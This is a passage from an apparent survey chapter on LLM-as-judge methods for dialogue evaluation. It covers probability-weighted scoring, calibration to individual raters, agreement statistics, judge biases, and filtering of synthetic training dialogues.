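The simplest score is the grade that the model writes. On a five-point scale, this produces many ties. But a language model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, and a developer who can read them knows how close the model came to writing a different grade. G-Eval, a method from 2023, uses these probabilities to compute an average grade:

score = Σ p(g) · g, summed over the possible grades g

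Suppose the judge gives Reply B a probability of 0.1 for grade 3, 0.3 for grade 4 and 0.6 for grade 5. The score is

0.1 · 3 + 0.3 · 4 + 0.6 · 5 = 4.5

Another reply, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 for the same grades, scores 4.85. The most likely grade is 5 for both replies, so only the weighted score distinguishes them.

If the model also gives probability to words that aren't grades, the developer divides the result by the total probability of the valid grades. If the model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the developer can estimate them by running the judge many times.

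A high average grade can hide a substantial chance that the reply is bad. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.875 to grade 5 and 0.125 to grade 1, the lowest grade, the average is still 4.5. For filtering replies, the probability of a bad grade may be more useful than the average.

Weighting a judge's possible grades by their probability helps a little in practice. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how satisfied a user would be with a conversation. On real conversations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.11 for the model's most likely grade and 0.14 for its probability-weighted grade, both too low to be of much use.

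### Calibrating a judge to individual raters

Hashemi and colleagues thought that part of the problem was the human ratings. People differ in how often they give the top grade and in whether they prefer short or detailed answers, so no single score can match them all. Their method, LLM-Rubric, therefore predicts how a particular person would rate a conversation.

The LLM first answers nine questions about the conversation, each in a separate prompt. One is about overall satisfaction, and the others cover naturalness, conciseness, redundancy, efficiency and the use of sources and citations. Most have a scale of 1 to 4. The probabilities of all the possible answers form a list x, which goes into a small neural network. Leaving out constant terms, the network computes the following for rater a:

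z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ) · x)

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ) · z₁)

p = softmax((V + Vᵃ) · z₂)

W₁, W₂ and V are weights shared by all raters, while weights marked *a* are specific to one rater. The function σ keeps values within a fixed range, and softmax converts the results into a probability for each grade. The predicted rating is the average of the grades weighted by these probabilities, as in G-Eval. The network first learns to predict a rater's answers to all nine questions, then trains further on overall satisfaction alone.

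For training data, the researchers had an LLM play the user in 250 conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, covering five dialogue systems and 50 topics. Three people from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings passed quality checks. For the final test, 13 of the same people held 223 conversations with three of the systems and rated their own. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings of overall satisfaction.

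| Prediction | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's most likely grade | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LLM's probability-weighted grade | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated, satisfaction question only | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric, all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric plus the rater's own answers to the other eight | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Calibration alone does little, and most of the gain comes from adding the detailed questions. The last row shows that people's own answers to those questions predict their satisfaction fairly well, so the main weakness is that the LLM answers the questions differently from people. On real conversations, its answers about redundancy, conciseness and efficiency had correlations of 0.06 or less with human answers. A newer model than GPT-3.5 might do better.

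The paper also reports a typical error of about 0.4 points for LLM-Rubric, half the 0.82 that results from always guessing the average rating. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlations. If both covered the same pooled ratings, a correlation of 0.40 would imply an error of at least

0.82 · √(1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.75

The researchers may have grouped the ratings differently for the two measures. Until that is clear, it is safer to rely on the correlations, which show a moderate improvement.

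Without the rater-specific weights, the correlation on real conversations falls from 0.35 to 0.20. But a developer needs past ratings from each person whose opinion the method will predict, so the method suits a company with a fixed team of annotators better than one with anonymous users.

A simpler way to use detailed questions is to average a judge's grades for several qualities. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) found that this average usually matched overall ratings of single replies better than the judge's own overall grade did. The gain was small for ChatGPT (from 0.54 to 0.56) and larger for some weaker models.

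### Early results from 2023

Zhang and colleagues ran the first broad test of LLMs as judges of dialogue. They tested 30 models on 12 datasets, six of single replies and six of whole dialogues. They also tested GPT-4 on the parts of the data that had human ratings. The table shows Pearson correlations between the models' scores and those ratings, averaged over five qualities.

| Judge | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
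|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Tulu-13B, an open model | 0.36 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 did best on the relevance of replies (0.70) and the coherence of dialogues (0.76), and worst on how specific a reply was (0.34). Its correlation with overall ratings of whole dialogues was 0.74. FED's best Spearman correlation on almost the same conversations was 0.44, so LLM judges were a large improvement.

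The usable human ratings of whole dialogues come from only one of the six datasets, which has 125 conversations. The researchers used GPT-4 to rate the rest, so the paper's main comparison of 30 models partly measures how closely each one agrees with GPT-4.

They also damaged good replies and dialogues and checked whether each judge lowered its score by more than a set margin. GPT-4 was not in this test. The table shows how often two of the strongest judges detected the damage.

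| Damage | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random reply instead of the real one | 39% | 62% |
| Wrong name in a reply | 16% | 39% |
| Reply that contradicts the history | 10% | 53% |
| Dialogue with its turns shuffled | 54% | 44% |
| Dialogue with some turns replaced | 73% | 49% |

ChatGPT had the higher average correlation of the two in the main comparison, yet it missed most of the damaged replies. Like the replies with wrong names, Reply A is worded well and is wrong only in its details. The rubric may partly explain the failure, because the judge was grading relevance, and a reply that contradicts the history can still be relevant.

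### Small judges in a 2025 competition

The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a research competition, produced a much weaker result. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry for scoring whole dialogues had an average Spearman correlation of 0.168 with human ratings over ten qualities. That entry was the organisers' own baseline, a prompt for Llama 3 8B. The two competing teams scored 0.150 and 0.136.

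Even the baseline's average correlation of 0.168 overstates its agreement with the human ratings, because the organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged. Its scores for trust, skill and proactivity had slightly negative correlations with the ratings, and counting these as negative lowers the average to 0.12.

The rules allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the result shows little about stronger judges. The qualities were also hard to tell apart, even for a person. Students chatted with a chatbot for about 15 turns and then rated whether it seemed "skilled", "talented" and "capable". The baseline's prompt defined skill and talent in almost the same words. The baseline's correlation on overall quality was higher, at 0.38.

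Small judges' rankings of chatbots may not match people's. Mistral's chatbot scored higher than the others on all the automatic metrics, but the students ranked it significantly lower.

### Faults that stronger judges miss

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) tested stronger judges on conversations between eight chatbots and LLMs playing the user. The test set has 100 conversations in each of six languages. Annotators rated each one from 1 to 5 overall and marked whether it contained any of eight faults, such as repetition, irrelevance or a lack of empathy.

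Of the six judges, GPT-4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the overall ratings, at 0.47. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.40, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correlation, at 0.30.

All six judges were good at recognising conversations without a given fault, with F1 scores above 0.8. For conversations that did contain a fault, even the best judges had F1 scores below 0.4 on lack of empathy, poor common sense and irrelevance. The two weakest judges scored below 0.2 on lack of empathy and poor common sense.

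Both results can be true because most faults are rare. If 10 of 100 conversations lack empathy, a judge that never reports the problem has an F1 of 0.95 for the label "no fault" and 0 for the label "fault". A developer who wants to find bad conversations needs the F1 for "fault".

One of the faults that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed is easy to see. A user asked whether the chatbot had recent data on global religious trends. The chatbot replied that it was an interesting trend and asked whether the user had seen any numbers. An annotator noted that the chatbot had not answered the question and gave the conversation 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it a 5 and described the replies as "consistently relevant".

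The annotators did not always agree with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 in English and 0.26 in Chinese for the overall rating, and about 0.4 to 0.5 for lack of empathy. This disagreement limits how well any judge could do, although people still found faults much more consistently than the judges did. The test may also favour GPT-4.1, because the researchers used that model to choose the conversations, so faults it tends to overlook are probably underrepresented.

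### What a mixture of judges adds

Subasic and colleagues describe UPHELD, a collection of conversations written by professional writers, such as one between a chef and a beginner who needs help with a recipe. Chatbots wrote alternative next turns. Five annotators compared each alternative with the writer's turn for content and style, and judged whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue. The abstract reports more than 36,000 annotations, while the main text reports 30,715 sets of ratings from five people each.

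Single LLM judges did poorly. The best one had a correlation of 0.40 with the content ratings and 0.35 with the style ratings. A much simpler score, the similarity between vector representations of the two turns, reached 0.58 and 0.41.

The researchers then trained models to predict the human ratings from all the automatic scores together. The best combination reached 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style, gains of 9% and 49% over the best single score. These gains average about 30%, the improvement the paper reports.

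Most of the scores in this "mixture of judges" compare the chatbot's turn with the human-written one, so the mixture isn't a reference-free metric. It also did not always transfer to other conversations. On a set of chatbot answers from a public website, the best mixture's correlation with style ratings fell to 0.04, although a different type of model trained on the same scores reached 0.54.

Only the question about reasonableness can be answered without a reference. The LLM judges' correlations with people on that question were between 0.00 and 0.13, but people's ratings varied little. Every chatbot's turns received more than 80% of the possible marks for reasonableness. Subasic and colleagues take the weak results as a reason to prefer references. The results could equally mean that current chatbots pass a yes-or-no question too easily for it to separate good turns from merely acceptable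 ones.

The judges did better where people agreed. A yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' most common answer 93% of the time when all five gave that answer, but 76% of the time when only two did. Some apparent errors by LLM judges therefore occur on turns with no clear right answer.

### How 87% agreement can give a kappa of 0.19

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that give emotional support over many sessions. GPT-4o graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on memory, personalisation and emotional support. The researchers compared its grades with human grades on 30 sampled dialogue examples. For one chatbot, 86.7% of the grades were identical, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.19.

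Kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If almost every grade is a 5, two raters will match most of the time even if they pay no attention to the dialogue. Here is an invented case with 30 dialogues:

| | Judge gives 5 | Judge gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives 5 | 25 | 2 |
| Person gives 4 | 2 | 1 |

The two raters agree on 26 of 30 dialogues, or 86.7%. Each scores 90% of the dialogues as 5, so chance agreement is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.867 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.26. If each had scored half the dialogues as 4 and half as 5, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 86.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.73.

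This is a ceiling effect, because most ratings are near the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues argue that the low kappa is misleading and that the share of identical grades better reflects how well the judge aligns with people. They are right that the low kappa doesn't prove the judge is bad, but the sample contains too few poor dialogues to show whether the judge would detect one, so the high match rate doesn't prove it's good. In the invented case, a program that always answered 5 would match the person 90% of the time, more often than the judge did.

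With a chatbot whose grades varied more, the result was more informative. Only 70% of the grades matched, but kappa was 0.57.

When GPT-4o had access to the earlier sessions, it scored the maximum of 5.00 on all three qualities, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge and the user. These scores leave no room to measure an improvement, and they may partly reflect the judge's preference for its own style, which the experiment can't separate from real quality.

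### Studies with higher agreement

Judges do much better when one of two dialogues contains a clear fault. *DialFork* (2026) pairs dialogues in which a chatbot follows a procedure with dialogues in which it deviates. The researchers compared 13 judges, all open models with different prompts and settings, with human annotators and kept the best one, Qwen3.6-35B. Given the dialogues without labels, it ranked one that followed the procedure above one that deviated 96% of the time. However, the researchers introduced the deviations deliberately, and faults in ordinary chat may be less distinct.

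Comparing an LLM judge with one person's ratings can also make the judge look worse than it is. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had people and two LLM judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4, choose which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. The judges agreed with people in 59% of ratings on average, with a kappa of 0.34. Two people agreed with each other less often, in 47% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.19.

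Much of the remaining disagreement came from ties. People called a tie in 22% of ratings, compared with 0.6% for Gemma 4 and 7.4% for GPT-5-mini. When both judges picked the same winner and the person also picked a winner, the judges' choice matched the person's 83% of the time. A developer could use the judges' verdicts where they agree and have people rate the other pairs.

Even a strong model can agree with human judges less on some qualities than on others. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged 50 samples from DailyDialog. After extensive work on the prompt, its correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only about 0.35 for style and the speaker's intent. The researchers then used only the two more reliable scores as training rewards.

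### Planted faults as a test of newer judges

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of recent models. It gives 21 frontier judges pairs of conversations based on documents about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair has a single fault planted in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, identifies the turn with the fault and chooses the correct type of fault from a list of seven.

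A judge that guesses at random picks the better conversation half the time. For a five-turn conversation, the chance that it gets all three answers right is 1/2 · 1/5 · 1/7, or 1 in 70. Requiring all three correct answers therefore removes most lucky guesses, including cases where a judge prefers the right conversation for the wrong reason.

The faults are ones that a capable chatbot might commit:

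- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled explanation
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain
- forgetting an instruction from early in the conversation
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the document answers

Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations separately from the same document, because if they differed only in the faulty turn, a judge could find the fault by comparing the texts. They also made sure that both users put the chatbot under the same pressure, since otherwise a judge could learn to pick the conversation with the easier questions. If one chatbot invents an answer to an unanswerable question, the other also gets an unanswerable question but admits that it doesn't know.

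A second model checked that the fault appeared only in the intended turn and that the document supported every other claim. Human reviewers still found incorrect labels among the pairs that most judges got wrong, so the researchers removed the hardest pairs. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but probably also removes some real faults that were very hard to detect.

The judges' ratings spanned almost 1,200 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. So on a pair where the best judge would succeed half the time, the weakest would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Several open models ranked above leading commercial ones, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its ability as a judge.

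The weaker judges also tended to assign most faults to the same category. Although prompts matter, rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not make it competitive with the best judges at the same cost.

### Biases in the judge

#### Changing the judge model

Providers regularly replace their models, so a developer's judge may change even if the chatbot does not. Earlier comparisons of judges on groundedness and chatbot ranking found that they disagree about which answers and systems are best. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate, using general questions and answers rather than dialogues.

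On a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 judged 46% correctly and the 4-billion version 62%. After correction for the number of comparisons, no other upgrade to the next size had a reliable effect on accuracy, and neither did any upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next. The best judge also changed with the test set. A newer judge may therefore change a chatbot's score without being more accurate.

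Some conclusions stay the same when the judge model changes. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 ranked chatbots in largely the same order.

#### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two replies, it may favour one because of its position in the prompt. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the replies and found that the verdict changed for 32% of pairs with the smallest Qwen3 model and for 12% to 15% with the MiniMax models. The rate for the newest MiniMax model was 15%.

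Over many comparisons, randomising the order of the two responses stops the judge's position bias from favouring one chatbot. It doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. For filtering, where individual verdicts matter, the developer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

#### Length

Yang and colleagues also padded answers with a fixed piece of harmless, generic text. Their measure of bias towards longer answers was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Better judges were less sensitive to padding, but none was completely unaffected.

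#### Language

The evidence on language is weaker. *TRILOGUE* (2026) uses an LLM judge to rate dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh. In samples of 200 dialogues per language, its main coherence score was 96.0 out of 100 in English, 97.0 in Russian and only 35.5 in Kazakh. However, the complete Kazakh collection scored 97.6, which suggests a problem with the sample or with the processing of the judge's answers rather than a strong bias against Kazakh.

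Even a stable difference in scores between languages would not prove that the judge is biased, because a chatbot may write worse Kazakh than English. Researchers need human ratings in each language to separate the two explanations. The low agreement between the Chinese annotators in *MEDAL* shows that reliable ratings can be hard to obtain.

#### Why more votes add little

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of an unreliable judge can improve accuracy, but the gain is limited because a model that misreads a dialogue once will often misread it in the same way again. If the judge were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of three verdicts would be right 89.6% of the time.

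Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation ρ between the errors of repeated votes. It was about 0.7 for the MiniMax models and above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. They then predicted the accuracy of a majority vote by letting the chance of a correct vote, q, vary from item to item. For three votes, the prediction is

accuracy = E[3q² − 2q³]

where E is the average over items, and q follows a beta distribution with mean p (the accuracy of a single vote) and a spread that grows with ρ. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the result is 80.5%, so two extra votes raise accuracy by half a percentage point. This formula predicted the measured results well. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

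Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, because the models made some of the same mistakes. The UPHELD mixture gained more, probably because it combined different kinds of measurement and used human ratings to set the weight of each.

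## Scoring a whole generated dialogue

Developers who need training data often have an LLM write complete dialogues, including the user's turns. The metrics described so far can score each chatbot reply, but the developer usually has to keep or discard the whole dialogue.

### How a mistake survives

In a generated dialogue, both speakers' lines come from a language model, often the same one. If one speaker makes an error, the other may agree with it, whereas a real user might notice and object.

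Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *MIND*, turned mathematical web pages into conversations to train a model on. One page asks how much of a second tin-and-lead alloy to mix with 100 kg of a first so that the result is between 40% and 50% tin. The first alloy holds 25 kg of tin, and the second is 60% tin. For x kg of the second alloy, the condition is

0.4 ≤ (25 + 0.6x) / (100 + x) ≤ 0.5

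which gives a range of 75 to 250 kg. In the generated conversation, two professors set the problem up correctly and then skip the calculation. One proposes 80 to 240 kg, and the other agrees and adds "Well done!" Each turn follows from the one before, so a coherence scorer has little to object to. Comparing the answer with the source doesn't help either, because the page lists both ranges among four options without marking the correct one.

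The user's turns can also introduce errors, as when the question "Why did the museum move here in 1984?" contains a false date. If the chatbot explains the move without mentioning the date, it implicitly accepts the error, and a metric that checks only the reply would miss it. *SKG-Eval* (2026) therefore requires a dialogue metric to detect replies that look acceptable alone but not alongside the earlier turns.

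### Which turns to score

Some dialogue benchmarks score only the last reply, some score every reply, and others score selected replies, according to *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs many benchmarks in one format. Scoring only the last reply makes little sense for training data, because a model may learn from every reply.

The user's turns need their own evaluation criteria. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate whether each user question was plausible and answerable from the documents. The annotators also rated the chatbot's answers for correctness and the whole dialogue for coherence and diversity.

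*DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) scores the simulated user instead of the chatbot. An LLM judge reads the conversation, decides whether an AI seems to be playing the human and, if so, identifies the first suspicious turn. The test's name, "UniEval", comes from an earlier project, BotChat. A trained metric for generated text has the same name but works differently.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed more than 90% of the time on six-turn dialogues, slightly more often than real people. A pass therefore means only that the user's turns look human to the judge. The test doesn't measure factual accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

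### What counts as the source

In the simplest case, one document supports the whole dialogue. Lee and colleagues also generated dialogues in which a search adds new passages to the source after every user turn, so the fifth answer may rely on a passage found for the first question. A metric that compares each answer with only the latest passages would mark such an answer as unsupported.

A metric that treats earlier turns as part of the source can miss errors that build on earlier ones. Suppose the fifth reply in a 20-reply dialogue wrongly gives 1984 as the year the museum moved, and four later replies build on this, for instance by mentioning a 40th anniversary in 2024. If the metric checks replies against the document alone, it marks all five as false. If it also counts earlier turns as evidence, it marks only the fifth as false, because the fifth supports the other four.

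A reasonable compromise is to extend Honovich and colleagues' idea of checking each kind of statement against its own source. The user's turns or persona can support statements about the user, but the chatbot's earlier replies should be used only to detect contradictions in its later ones.

Sometimes the source is generated too. *TOOLFLOW* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) produces dialogues in which an assistant uses tools such as a weather service, and an LLM makes up the tools' results. A reply is grounded if it matches the made-up result. That may be enough to teach a model to report results accurately, even if the results themselves are false.

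### Combining the scores

Suppose a metric scores each supported reply 1 and each false reply 0. The table shows the dialogue above under both readings of the source, and a much shorter dialogue.

| Dialogue | Supported replies | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with one false reply | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Long, with the error carried into four more replies | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Short, with one false reply | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

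The mean shows how often the chatbot is wrong, but with a pass mark of 0.9, the first dialogue would go into the training data with its false reply. The minimum shows whether the chatbot is ever wrong, but it doesn't distinguish a dialogue with one error from a dialogue full of them.

*UniDial-EvalKit* notes that some benchmarks score a dialogue by the mean and others by the minimum, so their scores partly reflect that choice. Its own default is the minimum. The average over a collection of dialogues also depends on whether one pools all the replies or averages the dialogue means. For the first and third dialogues in the table, pooling all 22 replies gives 0.91, while averaging the two dialogue means gives 0.73.

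The minimum is also very sensitive to the metric's own mistakes. If a metric wrongly rejects 3% of good replies, and its errors are independent, the chance that a flawless 20-reply dialogue passes is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

so the filter would discard almost half of the flawless dialogues. Q² rejected about 32% of consistent replies in its main test. At that rate, fewer than one flawless dialogue in 2,000 would pass. Longer dialogues suffer more, although *SKG-Eval* requires that length alone should not raise or lower a dialogue's score. One remedy is to have a stronger judge or a person recheck the lowest-scoring reply before discarding the dialogue.

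An LLM judge can also grade the dialogue as a whole. *ToolTurns* (2026) has a judge grade five aspects separately, each at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Correctness counts for 30% of the total; consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each; and adaptability for 10%. A dialogue with a completely wrong final answer and full marks for everything else would still score 0.70, so a filter should probably set a separate minimum for correctness. *ToolTurns* also warns against interpreting gaps in the second decimal place. If 4% of dialogues move up one level on an aspect, that aspect's average rises by 0.01.

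### Where to set the pass mark

A pass mark is useful only if the scores vary. Akter and colleagues used the same LLM to write conversations and to grade them from 1 to 5 on correctness, faithfulness, preservation of information and new knowledge. They planned to keep those that averaged at least 3, but the LLM labelled about 96% of the 140,000 conversations as high quality.

They then graded 20 conversations by hand. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores was 0.82 for correctness but only 0.03 for the overall score. The human graders cared most about whether the conversation kept the information in the source, while the judge often missed small losses. On "new knowledge", the human graders rewarded added explanations, but the judge gave higher marks for outside information that was difficult to verify.

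With only 20 conversations, both correlations are uncertain. The correlation for correctness probably depends on very few cases, since the graders considered 98% of the conversations correct. Akter and colleagues dropped the judge and instead removed conversations shorter than 50 tokens. That rule catches failed generations but would miss the example with the two professors.

A very strict pass mark doesn't solve the problem either. *DKL* (2026) kept only question-answer pairs that a judge rated 10 out of 10. This removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed, and it shrank the two datasets by 26% and 32%.

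A developer can also remove single replies instead of whole dialogues. Lee and colleagues split each dialogue into training examples, each containing one answer and the history before it, and had an LLM judge discard examples with an incorrect answer. This keeps the good parts of a dialogue. But if the judge discards the third answer, that answer is still in the history of the fourth example, so the model may still learn to continue from the mistake even though it no longer learns to write it.

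### Coherent dialogues with wrong answers

Annotators checked 712 answers in 294 of the dialogues that Lee and colleagues generated. They found 96.7% of the dialogues coherent but only 73.1% of the answers correct. Questions that the documents couldn't answer explain part of the gap, since 83.6% of the ratings for answerable questions were "correct". Two annotators gave the same verdict on correctness between 42% and 90% of the time, depending on the pair, so the 73.1% is a rough figure.

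A high coherence score is weak evidence that a dialogue is fit to train on. Wang and colleagues measured coherence by how often one turn entails the next and how similar neighbouring turns are. When an LLM planned the user's requests in advance, the entailment rate rose from 32.1% to 47.3%, and GPT-4's grade for coherence rose from 3.72 to 3.91. Both increases suggest that planning helps, although GPT-4 had also written the dialogues it graded. Neither entailment nor similarity would work well as a filter, since the previous turn rarely entails a good reply and may share little with it. Wang and colleagues instead filter with rules that find incomplete dialogues and badly formatted tool calls.

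Different metrics can also favour different generators. In *DiaSynth*, Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs write dialogues on the same topics and scored them with FED, G-Eval and GPTScore. GPTScore measures the probability that an LLM would answer "yes" when asked whether a dialogue has a given quality. The table shows the coherence scores for the dialogues generated with one of the two sets of example dialogues they used as prompts.

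| Generator | FED | GPTScore | G-Eval (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 0.954 | 0.029 | 2.631 |
| InternLM-2.5 | 0.844 | 0.007 | 2.999 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.968 | 0.019 | 2.997 |
| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.004 | 3.000 |

LLaMA-3 scores highest on FED, Phi-3 on GPTScore and GPT-4o on G-Eval. G-Eval also shows a ceiling effect, with three of the four generators within 0.003 points of the maximum.

Suresh and colleagues then trained four small models to summarise dialogues, using each generator's output in turn. The results were inconclusive because, on average, GPT-4o's data gave the best summaries according to BERTScore, while Phi-3's data gave the best according to ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score.

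### How quality changes over many turns

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, tested whether an LLM's replies get worse as a conversation continues. They used a negotiation training exercise in which a virtual character speaks 23 times after its greeting. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to each of the character's scripted lines, and 38 people each rated both versions of about half the turns.

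Ratings of the human-written lines rose slightly during the conversation, while ratings of the model's lines fell. On a 1-to-5 scale of overall quality, the model's lines lost 0.029 points per turn relative to the human-written lines, or about 0.64 points from the first turn to the last. Naturalness and fit with the context showed the same pattern.

A plain average could have hidden this, because Lu and colleagues report no significant difference in average overall quality. But when raters chose directly, most preferred the human-written line in 20 of the 23 turns, though this preference did not grow significantly over time.

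The user's lines came from the script, so the simulated user never reacted to the model's mistakes. In a fully generated dialogue, errors could spread further. But the model was small, and a stronger one might not decline in the same way.

The study also found that an LLM judge can be unreliable on generated dialogue. Without examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.63 for the human-written lines, but -0.001 for the model's lines. Adding six rated examples from the same conversation raised the correlation for the model's lines to 0.66. A developer may therefore need some human ratings of generated dialogue before an LLM judge is useful. With the improved judge, Lu and colleagues found a similar decline in three other exercises, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

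Comparing short dialogues with long ones is a less reliable way to detect a decline. Zhu and colleagues found that every model passed their human-likeness test less often at 12 turns than at 6. Because one suspicious turn is enough to fail, longer dialogues have more chances to fail even if the quality stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B passed 72.6% of the time at 6 turns. If the second half of a 12-turn dialogue passed at the same rate, independently of the first, about 53% would pass overall. The actual figure was 26.9%, so length alone probably doesn't explain that model's decline.

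Lee and colleagues report correctness by "turn depth", with 76.8% for the first group, 66.4% for the third and 84.4% for the fifth. The groups seem to be dialogues of different lengths, because their sizes match the total number of answers in dialogues of one to five turns. The figures therefore can't show whether answers get better or worse as a dialogue goes on.

### Does filtering lead to better models?

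The best test is to train one model on the filtered dialogues and another on a random selection of the same size. *ConsistentChat* (2025) did something close to this with conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. It trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on dialogues with high consistency scores, a random sample, and dialogues with low scores. The resulting models scored 6.70, 6.55 and 5.33 for consistency, respectively.

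Avoiding the worst dialogues therefore mattered much more than choosing the best. The result is also partly circular, because the same kind of score was used to select the data and grade the models.

Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, ran a broader test on Baize, a collection in which ChatGPT talks to itself. Each selection method picked 10,000 dialogues. Their own method works in two stages:

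1. It groups the dialogues into 1,000 clusters by what the user asks, then picks typical dialogues from each cluster while avoiding near-duplicates.
2. It removes dialogues whose answers have the wrong form, such as general advice in reply to a request for steps. It ranks the rest by how well each answer keeps to the names and things the user mentioned while adding new ones.

In the second stage, an LLM lists the entities in each answer. The answer's score is the share of those entities that the user has mentioned plus the share that are new to the chatbot's answers. The dialogue's score is the average over its turns. For example, suppose the entities in Reply A are the museum, 1974 and 1931. If the visitor has mentioned only the museum, and all three are new to the chatbot's answers, the reply scores 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. The correct museum sentence gets the same score, so this method selects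 for structure and variety rather than truth.

The table shows each method's average rank among ten options on 12 measures, where lower is better.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.00 | 7.25 |
| All dialogues | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| Random 10,000 | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| Best by one overall LLM grade | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| Best by *ConsistentChat*'s score | 4.58 | 4.75 |
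| Li and colleagues' method | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Selecting training dialogues by a single LLM grade was only a little better than selecting them at random, and for Llama it was worse than not training at all. The two-stage method ranked clearly first, but the ranks make the differences look larger than they are. On one benchmark, a GPT-4o judge gave Llama 8.00 out of 10 after training on random dialogues, 8.05 after selection by the LLM grade and 8.16 after the two-stage method. On another benchmark, the original Qwen model scored 7.71, higher than after training on any of the selections.

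Lee and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. On OR-QuAC, a test where answers are based on several retrieved passages, filtering raised Llama 2's word F1 against the reference answers from 0.153 to 0.225. On their other tests, it changed the score by 0.011 or less. Retrieved passages are noisier than a single chosen document, so the judge may have had more errors to remove. But the filtered data also left out all unanswerable questions, and the test contained only answerable ones, so some of the gain may come from that change.

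Filtering also seems to matter less when the generator is good. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a general toolkit for synthetic training data, compared filtered and unfiltered data from three sizes of generator. Filtering raised ROUGE-L by 3.1% with the smallest generator, from 0.523 to 0.539, and by 0.5% with the two larger ones. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest without filtering raised it more, to 0.573.

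Sometimes the main benefit of selecting examples with a judge is a smaller training set. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), which used single instructions and answers, training on 4,000 examples selected by a judge worked about as well as, but no better than, training on the full set, which was more than twice as large.

A metric may also reward qualities that have little to do with what a model learns from. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found that cleaning up a question-and-answer collection made from speech improved its judged quality without making it more useful for retrieval. Akter and colleagues saw something similar with their seven conversation styles. The two-professor style stayed closest to the source's wording, so an overlap score would have rated it highest. But it was the only style that didn't improve on training with the original web pages,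 with an average benchmark score of 29.1 against 29.2. The other six scored between 31.7 and 33.4. Akter and colleagues think the professors explained too little because each assumed the other already knew the subject.

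## How metrics mistake copying and length for quality

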